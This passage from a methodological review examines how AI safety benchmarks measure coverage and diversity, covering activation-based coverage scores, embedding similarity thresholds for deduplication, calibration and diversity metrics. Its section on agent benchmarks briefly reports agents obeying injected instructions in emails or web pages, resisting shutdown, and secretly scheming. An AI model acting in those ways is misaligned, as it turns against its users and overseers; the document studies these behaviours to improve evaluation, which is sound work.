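| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of intensity ranges, ten per direction, that some prompt falls into |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters, fitted to the calibration set, that some prompt falls into |
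| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that exceed 2.5 together for some prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with some prompt more than 8 units from the centre |

Wei and colleagues wanted these scores to rise when a test set gains prompts that get harmful replies, and to stay put when it gains paraphrases or harmless prompts. They tested this on three open models with about seven billion parameters each, using prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. For comparison, they computed five older scores based on the activity of individual neurons. The table gives the average change after adding each kind of prompt to a base set:

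| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron scores, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron scores, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron scores are clearly unsuitable, since harmless requests raised them most. RACC does much better, though paraphrases on ORBench still raised it more than half as much as new requests did. Paraphrases there raised one of the six scores, top-k feature coverage, about as much as new requests did (15.4% and 15.2%).

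Wei and colleagues tested coverage more directly by building sets of 100 ORBench prompts from two, five or ten harm categories. Going from two categories to ten raised RACC by 52% and the neuron scores by 1%. RACC can therefore detect when a set covers a wider range of risks, even if the number of prompts stays the same. But Wei and colleagues didn't run a sentence encoder on the same sets, so it's unclear whether RACC would beat that method, which takes less compute.

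### Hidden states are embeddings too

A hidden state is also a vector that represents a text, so the proxy argument applies to RACC as well. The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which they differ most, whether in harm, length or wording. Wei and colleagues examined five of the ten leading directions and found recognizable themes, including deception, violence and self-harm, which is encouraging. However, the prompt that added most to pairwise concept coverage was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, which looks harmless.

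The calibration set also limits what RACC can reward. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two harm categories and tested it on prompts from two others, which scored 25% lower than prompts from the calibrated categories. They reasonably take this as a sign that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a benchmark about a new kind of harm could score worse than one that repeats familiar harms.

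RACC's fixed thresholds make its coverage scores hard to compare across models. On SorryBench, the base set's safety feature coverage was 0.53 for Vicuna, 0.49 for Llama 2 and 0.99 for Qwen 2.5. The prompts came from the same benchmark, so most of this difference probably reflects the scale of each model's activations. Qwen's score had almost no room to rise when Wei and colleagues added prompts. They offer a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration data, which should help. RACC also needs access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models, and Wei and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters.

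### What a list leaves out

The best objection to counting categories is that grids, policies and calibration sets all begin with harms that somebody has already named. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five test known problems from other areas of machine learning that safety evaluations usually ignore, and two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. Still, most of these benchmarks could cover their own lists completely without revealing anything about risks outside them.

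Labels can also be too coarse. The review cites a finding that prompts under one label, "violent wrongdoing", split into separate clusters, such as practical planning and fictional role-play. A model might refuse one and help with the other, and a count of labels would miss the difference. The review recommends clustering to find such divisions, much as supporters of embeddings do.

Counting categories gives each one equal weight, even though some come up far more often than others. The review suggests multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real queries that fall into it. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate prompts. Weighted by how often each subject appears in a collection of real chatbot conversations, its estimated failure rates are about 1 in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate. This weighting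 still leaves out severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm. An embedding map shows neither frequency nor severity, so evaluators would have to add both whichever method they chose.

### When the risk is not in the prompt

Embeddings of prompts are least informative for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. The danger comes mainly from a user's harmful request in only four of them, and from the agent's surroundings, such as malicious instructions in an email or web page, in 13. Nine focus on interactions between agents, eight on incentives built into the task, and six on the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

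The AgentDojo benchmark has 629 security tests built on 97 user tasks in areas like banking and travel. An encoder given only the users' requests would place them among ordinary errands, and deduplication would leave at most 97 of the 629 tests. In OpenAgentSafety, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where it was possible. A third benchmark tests for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, a change that might not show up in the wording of a request. Evaluators could embed the whole scenario, including files and tool outputs, but many scenarios would exceed a small encoder's length limit, and the distances between embeddings would reflect a lot of irrelevant text.

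Category counts work better here, because a category can describe an action or a setting. They can still make coverage look deeper than it is. Li, Fung and colleagues found seven benchmarks that focus on agents' memory. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes a long conversation to save space, a failure that needs no attacker. Nine focus on risks from interactions between agents, but all run in isolated test environments with a restricted set of tools. No benchmark focuses mainly on robustness, which includes behaving equally safely when a request is reworded.

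They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. The 0.10 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because one benchmark, InjecAgent, barely ranked the models. Ten of the eleven with complete results tied at zero on it.

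AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, so a count of risk categories would put them in the same category. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a failure rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent.

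## Whether a similarity threshold means the same thing for every encoder

Even evaluators who prefer to count policies or categories tend to use embeddings somewhere. Hu and colleagues, for example, used them to count the topics within each policy. Deduplication also needs a similarity threshold. A threshold of 0.8 is strict with some encoders and excludes very little with others, so a result like "11% of the prompts are unique" depends on the encoder as well as the prompts.

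### Why encoders score in different ranges

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would nearly always have a cosine close to zero. It would typically differ from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each embedding, or 0.05 for MiniLM's 384 entries and 0.04 for the more common 768. Anisotropic encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so unrelated texts also score high, and only a small range of scores is left to distinguish them from paraphrases.

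Contrastive training does not directly prevent this, because its loss depends only on differences between cosines. If every cosine in a batch rose by the same amount, the numerator and denominator of the loss would grow by the same factor, leaving the loss unchanged. Training requires a text to be closer to its partner than to mismatched texts, even if those are also close.

The temperature τ controls how much closer the partner has to be than the mismatched texts. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 mismatched texts that all have the same cosine to a given text. At the temperature of 0.05 that González-Márquez and colleagues used, the partner's cosine has to be 0.5 higher than theirs to bring the loss to about 0.04. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.1 is enough. An encoder trained at 0.01 can therefore reach a low training loss while giving nearly every pair of texts a cosine between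 0.7 and 1.

E5, a general-purpose encoder, was trained with a temperature of 0.01. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) found that E5 gave a cosine of at least 0.8 to 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test set, although people rated only about a quarter of them that similar. Tacheny mentions temperature as one training choice that affects the range of cosines, but didn't vary it in an experiment. Contrastive training has also been proved to favour an even spread of embeddings in the limit, which would work against such high cosines. Measuring an encoder's range is therefore safer than predicting it from the training settings.

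### What random safety prompts score

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured the range of eleven encoders on safety prompts. They drew 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, shuffled them, split them into two halves and compared every prompt in one half with every prompt in the other. That makes 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. They needed the result for a study of how far apart encoders place safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and they used each encoder's mean to put the scores on a common footing:

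normalized cos = (cos − mean) / (1 − mean)

This moves the average random pair to 0 and leaves identical texts at 1. For SBERT-all, a relative of MiniLM and MPNet, the mean was 0.092, so a raw cosine of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.092)/(1 − 0.092) = 0.78. For ST5-Base, an encoder built on the T5 language model, the mean was 0.721, so the same raw cosine becomes (0.8 − 0.721)/(1 − 0.721) = 0.28. The last column below gives this conversion for every encoder.

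| Encoder | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Raw 0.8, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-all | 0.092 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.78 |
| SBERT-paraphrase | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.77 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.127 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.77 |
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.135 | 0.75 |
| Unsup-SimCSE | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.379 | 0.373 | 0.081 | 0.68 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.067 | 0.62 |
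| ST5-XL | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.061 | 0.45 |
| ST5-XXL | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.053 | 0.42 |
| ST5-Large | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.053 | 0.36 |
| ST5-Base | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.043 | 0.28 |

At a threshold of 0.7, more than half of these random pairs would count as duplicates under ST5-Base. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 3% would still count at 0.8, giving each prompt in a set of 500 about 16 spurious duplicates. For SBERT-all, 0.8 is more than six standard deviations above the mean. An equally strict threshold for ST5-Base would be about 0.94.

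The normalization needs only a sample of prompts and no human ratings. It also partly evens out the spread of the scores. The raw standard deviations differ by a factor of three, and the normalized ones by a factor of less than two.

But the mean depends on the mix of prompts as well as the encoder. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that security texts tend to have high cosines with one another by default, partly because they share technical terms. When the model's developers searched their training data for overlaps with test questions, they raised their threshold to 0.8 to avoid matching general discussions of security. A benchmark of only hacking requests would probably need a higher threshold than BeaverTails does, even with the same encoder. The normalization also uses only random pairs and identical texts, so it can't show how an encoder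 scores two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

### Thresholds in use and how their users chose them

Builders of safety datasets use similarity thresholds for several purposes. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) grouped about 105,000 descriptions of jailbreak tactics from real chats into 5,700 clusters. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents assemble a benchmark from two million harmful prompts. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected everyday messages that can lead a chatbot to flatter users or pose as human. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) generated attack scenarios for agents, and *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) removed similar images from a dataset of text and pictures.

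Dataset builders outside safety face the same choice. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deduplicated prompts for image generators, *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) deduplicated patients' questions, and *FACTors* (2025) matched claims that several fact-checking organizations had examined.

| Dataset | Encoder | Threshold | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
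| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Nomic Embed v1 | 0.75 | None stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.75 | An "empirical analysis", without figures |
| Huang and colleagues | MiniLM | 0.85 | None stated; hand check afterwards |
| Kumar and colleagues | Sentence-BERT, version not named | 0.7 | None stated |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | CLIP, for images | 0.95 | None stated |
| Ma and colleagues | MiniLM | 0.8 | A histogram of similarities |
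| *SimpleQA Verified* | Gemini | 0.77 | "Works well" |
| *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* | text-embedding-3-large | 0.75 | Hand checks at several thresholds |
| *FACTors* | Sentence-BERT | 0.88 | 1,000 hand-labelled pairs |

None of the five safety datasets has a published test behind its threshold. Zhu and colleagues come closest. Their agents usually chose 0.9, which left too many repeats in the data, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.75. They also had the agents use a newer encoder instead of older ones such as MiniLM. Choosing a new threshold for a new encoder is sensible, but without figures it's hard to tell how many distinct prompts the lower threshold removed. They then used 0.75 to compare their benchmark's redundancy with that of four others, and theirs was the least redundant. The comparison probably favours their benchmark, because they had already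 deduplicated it at that threshold.

The hand check by Huang and colleagues is some evidence that a threshold of 0.85 is too high for MiniLM to catch every repeat, at least among short everyday messages. After deduplication at 0.85 left 368 messages, they removed another 46 by hand, some because they weren't in English and others because they were similar messages that deduplication had missed. Ma and colleagues used the same encoder at 0.8 and removed 88% of their 44.8 million prompts. A difference of 0.05 might matter a great deal in a collection that repetitive, but they give no count for other thresholds.

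Kumar and colleagues set 0.7 as the highest similarity allowed between two scenarios, but they checked only that the mean similarity within each risk category stayed below 0.7. This check is weak, because a set in which every scenario had an exact copy could easily pass it with SBERT-all, where unrelated prompts have a mean similarity of 0.092. But with ST5-Base, a random selection from BeaverTails would fail the same check.

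Some benchmark builders choose a threshold by convention. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark of reworded maths problems, defends 0.85 as a widely recognized cut-off for near-duplicates. Two of the papers it cites in support date from 2003 and 2011, long before Sentence-BERT, so they provide no evidence about the encoders in use now.

*FACTors* has the best-supported threshold in the table. Its builders checked pairs of claims at different similarities and found few matches below 0.75. They then sampled 1,000 pairs, spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, and labelled each by hand as the same claim or not. Of the sampled pairs above the chosen threshold of 0.88, 95% were the same claim. Precision on the whole dataset is probably lower, because real pairs are likely to be more common just above 0.88, where matches are more doubtful, than near 1. The builders acknowledge that some false matches remain.

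A threshold tested on one kind of material doesn't carry over to other kinds either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how often training texts duplicated the meaning of coding problems from test sets, using 128,408 pairs. Duplicates were very rare below a cosine similarity of 0.35, and the best practical threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6. The 0.88 threshold from *FACTors* would probably have missed many of the duplicates.

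### Calibrating scores against human ratings

Tacheny tested whether human ratings can put different encoders' similarity scores on one scale. The ratings came from the STS Benchmark, in which people scored sentence pairs from 0 to 5 for similarity. Tacheny rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1, fitted the calibration on 5,749 pairs, and tested it on a separate 1,379.

Before calibration, all six encoders ranked the test pairs in an order fairly close to the human one, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. However, the same raw cosine corresponded to different human ratings depending on the encoder. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was between 0.70 and 0.76 for MiniLM, MPNet and a version of MPNet trained on paraphrases, 0.63 for BGE, and about 0.2 for E5 and GTE.

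People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher. For each encoder, the table shows the share of pairs it would accept at a threshold of 0.8 and its precision, the share of those accepted pairs that people also rated 0.8 or higher.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted at raw 0.8 | Precision at raw 0.8 | Precision at calibrated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| Paraphrase MPNet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
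| MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| BGE | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| E5 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| GTE | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

At a raw threshold of 0.8, GTE accepts practically every pair that people rated as similar, but seven in ten of the pairs it accepts are wrong. MPNet accepts fewer wrong pairs but misses nearly half of the similar ones. It accepts 17.5% of all pairs, and 73.4% of those are correct, so its correct matches make up about 13% of all pairs, compared with the 24.5% that people rated as similar. Even MiniLM and MPNet, which come from the same library and have similar training data, differ by a factor of 1.5 in how many pairs they accept.

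The calibration in the last column uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts a cosine s into an estimated human rating:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

Tacheny fitted a and b separately for each encoder to minimize the squared difference between g(s) and the human ratings. The slope a stretches a narrow band of cosines over the scale, and b shifts the curve so that g(s) is 0.5, the middle of the scale, at s = −b/a.

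In an invented example, one encoder has widely spread scores (a = 5, b = −3) and another has crowded scores (a = 17, b = −15). Calibration converts a raw cosine of 0.8 to 0.73 for the first encoder and 0.20 for the second. To apply a calibrated threshold of 0.8, a user would accept raw cosines above 0.88 with the first and above 0.96 with the second.

After calibration, the same threshold of 0.8 gave every encoder a precision of about 80% to 85%. Tacheny repeated the test with beta calibration and isotonic regression, which fit more flexible curves, and across all three methods, precision ranged from 78.9% to 85.9%. The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.18 to between 0.07 and 0.08. Calibration changes only the reported score, whereas earlier remedies for anisotropy change the embeddings, so users have to recompute them all.

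The choice of curve matters for deduplication, which often uses high thresholds. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the sigmoid can't exceed g(1), which is 0.88 for both invented encoders. None of the calibrated scores in Tacheny's test set reached 0.9 with the sigmoid, and a benchmark builder who set the threshold there would find no duplicates. Tacheny recommends one of the other two curves for thresholds above 0.85.

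### What calibration cannot repair

All three curves only rise or stay level, so they never reverse the order of two pairs. For someone who uses a single encoder, calibration therefore only helps in choosing a raw threshold and doesn't make the encoder better at recognizing duplicates.

This matters because encoders differ in how they rank pairs by similarity, as well as in the scale of their scores. Tacheny took every combination of two test pairs and checked whether two encoders ranked them in the same order. Depending on the encoders, the order differed in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, compared with half for two random orderings. Suppose one encoder places two phishing requests closer together than two stalking requests, and another encoder does the reverse. With a threshold between the two similarities, using the first encoder would remove a phishing prompt from the benchmark, and using the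 second would remove a stalking prompt. No calibration of this kind can make the two encoders agree on both pairs.

The 8.0% to 14.8% range may understate the problem for deduplication. Many of the combinations compare a near-paraphrase with an unrelated pair, which is easy, while a deduplication threshold has to separate pairs that are all fairly close. Two encoders with the same 80% precision can also accept different pairs. The STS Benchmark is part of a widely used test suite for encoders, so developers have had a reason to do well on it, and agreement could easily be worse on harmful prompts.

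The scale also depends on what the raters were asked. Tacheny applied the fitted curves, unchanged, to two other datasets, SICK-R with 9,927 pairs and STR-2022 with 5,231. People had rated how related the sentences in each pair were, which is a looser standard than similarity. The calibrated scores were too low for every encoder. Calibration increased the error for MiniLM and both versions of MPNet. On STR-2022, MPNet's average error rose from 0.05 to 0.14. The six encoders stayed comparable with one another because their scores were all off in the same direction. Tacheny thinks the difference in instructions is the most likely cause, but the sentences differed too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The error was smallest near 0.8, which is mildly reassuring for people who use high thresholds.

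Benchmark builders need to know whether a model's response to one prompt makes another prompt redundant, which is a different standard from similarity or relatedness. Two requests for the same poison under different names might be redundant, and two nearly identical requests might not be if one concerns a child. It is hard to find a calibration based on harmful prompts that people have rated for redundancy. The closest is the normalization by Kim and colleagues, which uses no human ratings.

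The procedure in *FACTors* would be a practical way to fill this gap. A team could label about a thousand pairs of prompts from its own collection as redundant or not, then pick a threshold at which few distinct prompts would be lost. The labels don't depend on the encoder, so the team could reuse them to set a threshold for each candidate encoder and to see which encoder ranks the pairs best. But it would need to use several encoders to choose the pairs. If it labelled only pairs that MiniLM places close together, it would miss the redundant pairs that MiniLM places far apart, and so would overrate MiniLM.

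## Whether diversity scores rank benchmarks the same way under every encoder

Unlike deduplication, a diversity score doesn't require a threshold. But it still uses the encoder's similarities, and each encoder has its own scale.

The most common score is the simple average described earlier, usually called mean pairwise distance. For n embeddings it is

MPD = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

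Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted an alternative from ecology, where researchers compute the effective number of species in a population. To calculate it, one puts the cosines in an n × n matrix K and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These are never negative and always sum to 1. Roughly, each gives the share of the set that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. Then

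Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If every pair has a cosine of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

Mean pairwise distance grows more slowly as a set becomes more varied. If a large benchmark has m equally common categories, and cosine similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 12 categories to 24 then raises the mean distance only from 0.92 to 0.96, while the Vendi Score doubles from 12 to 24.

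Real encoders rarely give unrelated prompts a cosine of exactly 0. On random pairs of safety prompts, the average cosine was 0.092 for SBERT-all and 0.721 for ST5-Base. Suppose every pair in a set of 100 unrelated prompts had the encoder's average similarity, s. The scaled similarity matrix K/n would then have one large eigenvalue, (1 + 99s)/100, and 99 small ones of (1 − s)/100.

| | SBERT-all (s = 0.092) | ST5-Base (s = 0.721) |
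|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, 100 prompts | 0.101 | 0.724 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Vendi Score, 100 prompts | 86 | 6.4 |
| Vendi Score, 200 prompts | 164 | 7.8 |

The same prompts look varied under SBERT-all but repetitive under ST5-Base. Doubling the number of unrelated prompts nearly doubles the Vendi Score under SBERT-all but raises it by less than a quarter under ST5-Base. A published Vendi Score therefore means little unless the encoder and the number of prompts are reported with it. For this reason, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same encoder.

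The Vendi Score also can't exceed the number of entries in each embedding, because the similarity matrix K has at most that many non-zero eigenvalues. MiniLM embeddings have 384 entries, so AILuminate's 24,000 prompts could score no more than 384 under that encoder.

### Why the order can change

Comparing benchmarks under one encoder removes the difference in scale, but a different encoder may still reverse their order. Consider two invented sets of three prompts. Set A has two nearly identical phishing requests and an unrelated one about stalking, with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0 and 0. Set B has three loosely related fraud requests, and each pair has a similarity of 0.4. If a lower average similarity counts as more diverse, A is more diverse than B, with an average of 0.3 against 0.4. A second encoder gives the square of each similarity, so it ranks all six pairs in the same order,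 but the averages become 0.27 for A and 0.16 for B, which makes B the more diverse set.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, first encoder | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mean pairwise distance, second encoder | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Vendi Score, first encoder | 2.16 | 2.59 |
| Vendi Score, second encoder | 2.33 | 2.93 |

By mean pairwise distance, set A is more diverse under the first encoder and set B is more diverse under the second. So two encoders can put all the pairs in the same order by distance and still differ on which set is more diverse. The problem is worse with real encoders, because Tacheny found that they also order the pairs differently.

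The Vendi Score favours B both times because it penalizes the near-duplicate in A more heavily, so the two scores disagree under the first encoder. Agreement between them is only weak confirmation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that both come from the same similarity matrix, so they would be expected to agree.

Which of these sets is really more diverse depends on the meaning of "diverse". A framework that Stirling published in 2007 separates three components:

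- **Variety** is the number of categories. A benchmark that tests twelve hazards has more variety than one that tests three.
- **Balance** is how evenly the prompts are spread over the categories. A benchmark with 100 prompts on each of twelve hazards has more balance than one with 1,145 prompts on phishing and five on each of the other eleven, though both have 1,200 prompts.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another. Phishing, invoice fraud, romance scams and fake charities have low disparity. Phishing, stalking, self-harm and nerve agents have high disparity.

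If each distinct request counts as a category, set B has more variety than set A, but A has more disparity. Any single score has to weight variety against disparity.

### Testing the scores themselves

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based scores on these components. Its benchmark, EmbDivBench, contains sequences of five 10,000-item datasets in which one component increases while the other two stay fixed.

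For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50. For balance, the least even dataset has half its items in one category and another 30% in the next four, while the most even has equal numbers in all 50. For disparity, every dataset has 50 categories, which fall into 10 to 50 broader groups.

Su and colleagues built two versions. The simulated version consists of random points scattered around centres in a 384-dimensional space, with no text or encoder. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia embedded with MiniLM, with article topics as categories and wider subject areas as groups. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each score recovered the true order. The correlation is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0.9 if two neighbouring datasets out of five are swapped. They averaged the results over five random versions of each sequence.

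On the simulated data, six of the 21 scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with all three components, with little variation between repeats. None did on the Wikipedia data. The scores tracked disparity least well in both versions, and no score responded to only one component. A rise in any of these scores therefore doesn't show whether a benchmark gained new categories or only became better balanced.

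Mean pairwise distance was among the six on simulated data, but its average correlation fell by roughly half on Wikipedia. Several other scores did much better there:

| Score | What it measures | Average correlation, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each item's distances are spread over the other items | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Squared distances from items to the centres of their k-means clusters | 0.85 |
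| Chamfer Distance | Average distance to the nearest other item | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of distinct items | 0.77 |

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance and recommend Graph Entropy for a single overall score. For variety, they recommend Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion, which is the total length of the shortest network of links connecting every item. They also prefer MST Dispersion for disparity, though they describe it as the best available option rather than a reliable one.

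These recommendations might not carry over to safety benchmarks. EmbDivBench contains no safety prompts, and its sentences are 100 to 300 characters long, much shorter than many jailbreaks. Topics such as anthropology and materials science also have distinct vocabularies, while many harmful requests start with the same words. On the other hand, about 18% of the sentences one researcher checked didn't reflect their assigned topic, which makes the test harder. Two real benchmarks would usually differ in all three components, and EmbDivBench provides no way to determine which should rank higher.

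### A blind spot in Graph Entropy

Graph Entropy turns each item's distances dᵢⱼ into shares and adds up the entropy of those shares:

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ log fᵢⱼ

Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. The 100 unrelated prompts above would score 100 × log 99, or about 460, under both SBERT-all and ST5-Base. The normalization by Kim and colleagues also multiplies every distance by a constant, so Graph Entropy already includes this correction.

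Graph Entropy, however, ignores how large the distances are. A hundred paraphrases of one phishing request would also score 460, the maximum, if they were all equally far apart. EmbDivBench wouldn't reveal this problem, because even its least varied datasets have ten categories. Graph Entropy alone is therefore not enough for a benchmark builder who worries about repeated requests. Chamfer Distance is more sensitive to repeats, but it can be too sensitive. A set of 260 different requests, each with an exact copy, would score zero.

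Graph Entropy also barely changes in practice. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for these scores, measured 1,000 lines of news and then a 1,000-item mix of news and scientific abstracts. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 138, but Graph Entropy fell slightly, from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5. The maximum for 1,000 items is about 6,906.8, so both Graph Entropy values were within 0.14% of it.

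### EmbDivBench with other encoders

Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with two much larger encoders, Qwen3 with eight billion parameters and E5 with seven billion. The broad findings held, with graph-based scores still the best group on average and disparity still the hardest component.

The results for individual scores changed more between encoders. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on both variety and balance with MiniLM embeddings and reasonably well on both with Qwen3. With E5, it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. MST Dispersion's correlation for disparity was only 0.68 with MiniLM but averaged 0.70 over the three encoders, which is why the paper recommends it for disparity.

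Most scores had higher correlations with Qwen3 than with MiniLM. This may overstate Qwen3's advantage, because the researchers had used the same encoder to choose subject areas and topics whose names were far apart. The categories were therefore probably well separated in Qwen3's embedding space.

With an encoder trained to recognize writing style, none of the scores could measure diversity of topic, as expected. The *emb-diversity* paper shows how much the choice of encoder can change a score. On about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models, written to the same prompts, the Vendi Scores were 89.0 and 83.8 with MPNet, and 3.3 and 1.57 with the style encoder. The human essays scored higher with both encoders, by 6% with MPNet and by a factor of about two with the style encoder.

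### When a ranking holds up

Some published rankings stay the same when the encoder changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, studied whether language models produce less varied ideas when several copies debate before answering. They concluded that ordinary debate reduces variety and that their modified version, Creative-MAD, increases it. They computed their main scores with MiniLM, then recomputed the Vendi Scores with four other encoders for one model and one set of scientific prompts. Each score covers five answers to the same prompt, so the maximum is 5.

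| Encoder | One model, no debate | Ordinary debate | Creative-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
| Jina v3 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BGE | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.36 |

Creative-MAD came first of six methods under every encoder, 10% to 20% ahead of the runner-up. The full rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with MiniLM's. The finding that ordinary debate reduces variety is less secure, because it rests on gaps of 1% to 3% under four encoders and the order reverses under Qwen3. The scores themselves are not comparable across encoders, since Creative-MAD scores lower under BGE than ordinary debate does under MiniLM.

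Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to compare sets of answers from Creative-MAD and ordinary debate. The human judge found Creative-MAD's set more diverse for 35 of 40 prompts, and its Vendi Score was higher for 38. This supports the overall ranking, but the reported 88% agreement on individual prompts is less impressive, because at these rates the two measures would agree about 84% of the time by chance.

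A ranking is most likely to hold across encoders when the gap is large, the sets are the same size, the texts are of similar length and the encoders respond to the property of interest. Nguyen and colleagues met several of these conditions because they compared equal numbers of answers to identical prompts. Benchmarks from different teams vary in size, length and style as well as in the risks they test, so their rankings are probably less stable. A 2% difference in Vendi Score between two such benchmarks would be weak evidence that one is more diverse, even if one encoder gave it consistently.

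Trying several encoders is a better check if they were trained on different kinds of data. Another option is to add a score that uses no embeddings. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses one that groups answers with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

### The claim that no universal score exists

Kompaneets (2026) argues in *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* that no single measure of meaning is independent of how the text is represented. The paper describes a text by three coordinates computed from its sentence embeddings. Novelty is the text's distance from a collection of neutral sentences, breadth is its range of distinct ideas, and integration is how closely those ideas are connected. Breadth is closely related to the Vendi Score because both use the exponential of an entropy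 of eigenvalues.

The theorem is about single numbers that combine the three coordinates, after normalizing each one against a reference collection. It states that such a number can have at most one of these properties:

- It changes little when someone paraphrases the text, and its value for two texts joined together follows from their separate values.
- It reliably puts a set of test passages in the expected order.
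- It ranks texts similarly under similar encoders, using the same reference collection and no refitting.

The proof is not convincing as a general result. To show that the first two properties conflict, Kompaneets argues that only min-max normalization, which maps the lowest reference value to 0 and the highest to 1, changes gradually enough to tolerate paraphrases. But a smooth S-shaped curve fitted to the reference collection would also change gradually. The proof then relies on an experiment in which one min-max score passed only 21 of 28 ordering checks, which doesn't rule out better scores. The argument about encoders shows that a text's value can change from one encoder to another, but not that paraphrases get different values under a single encoder.

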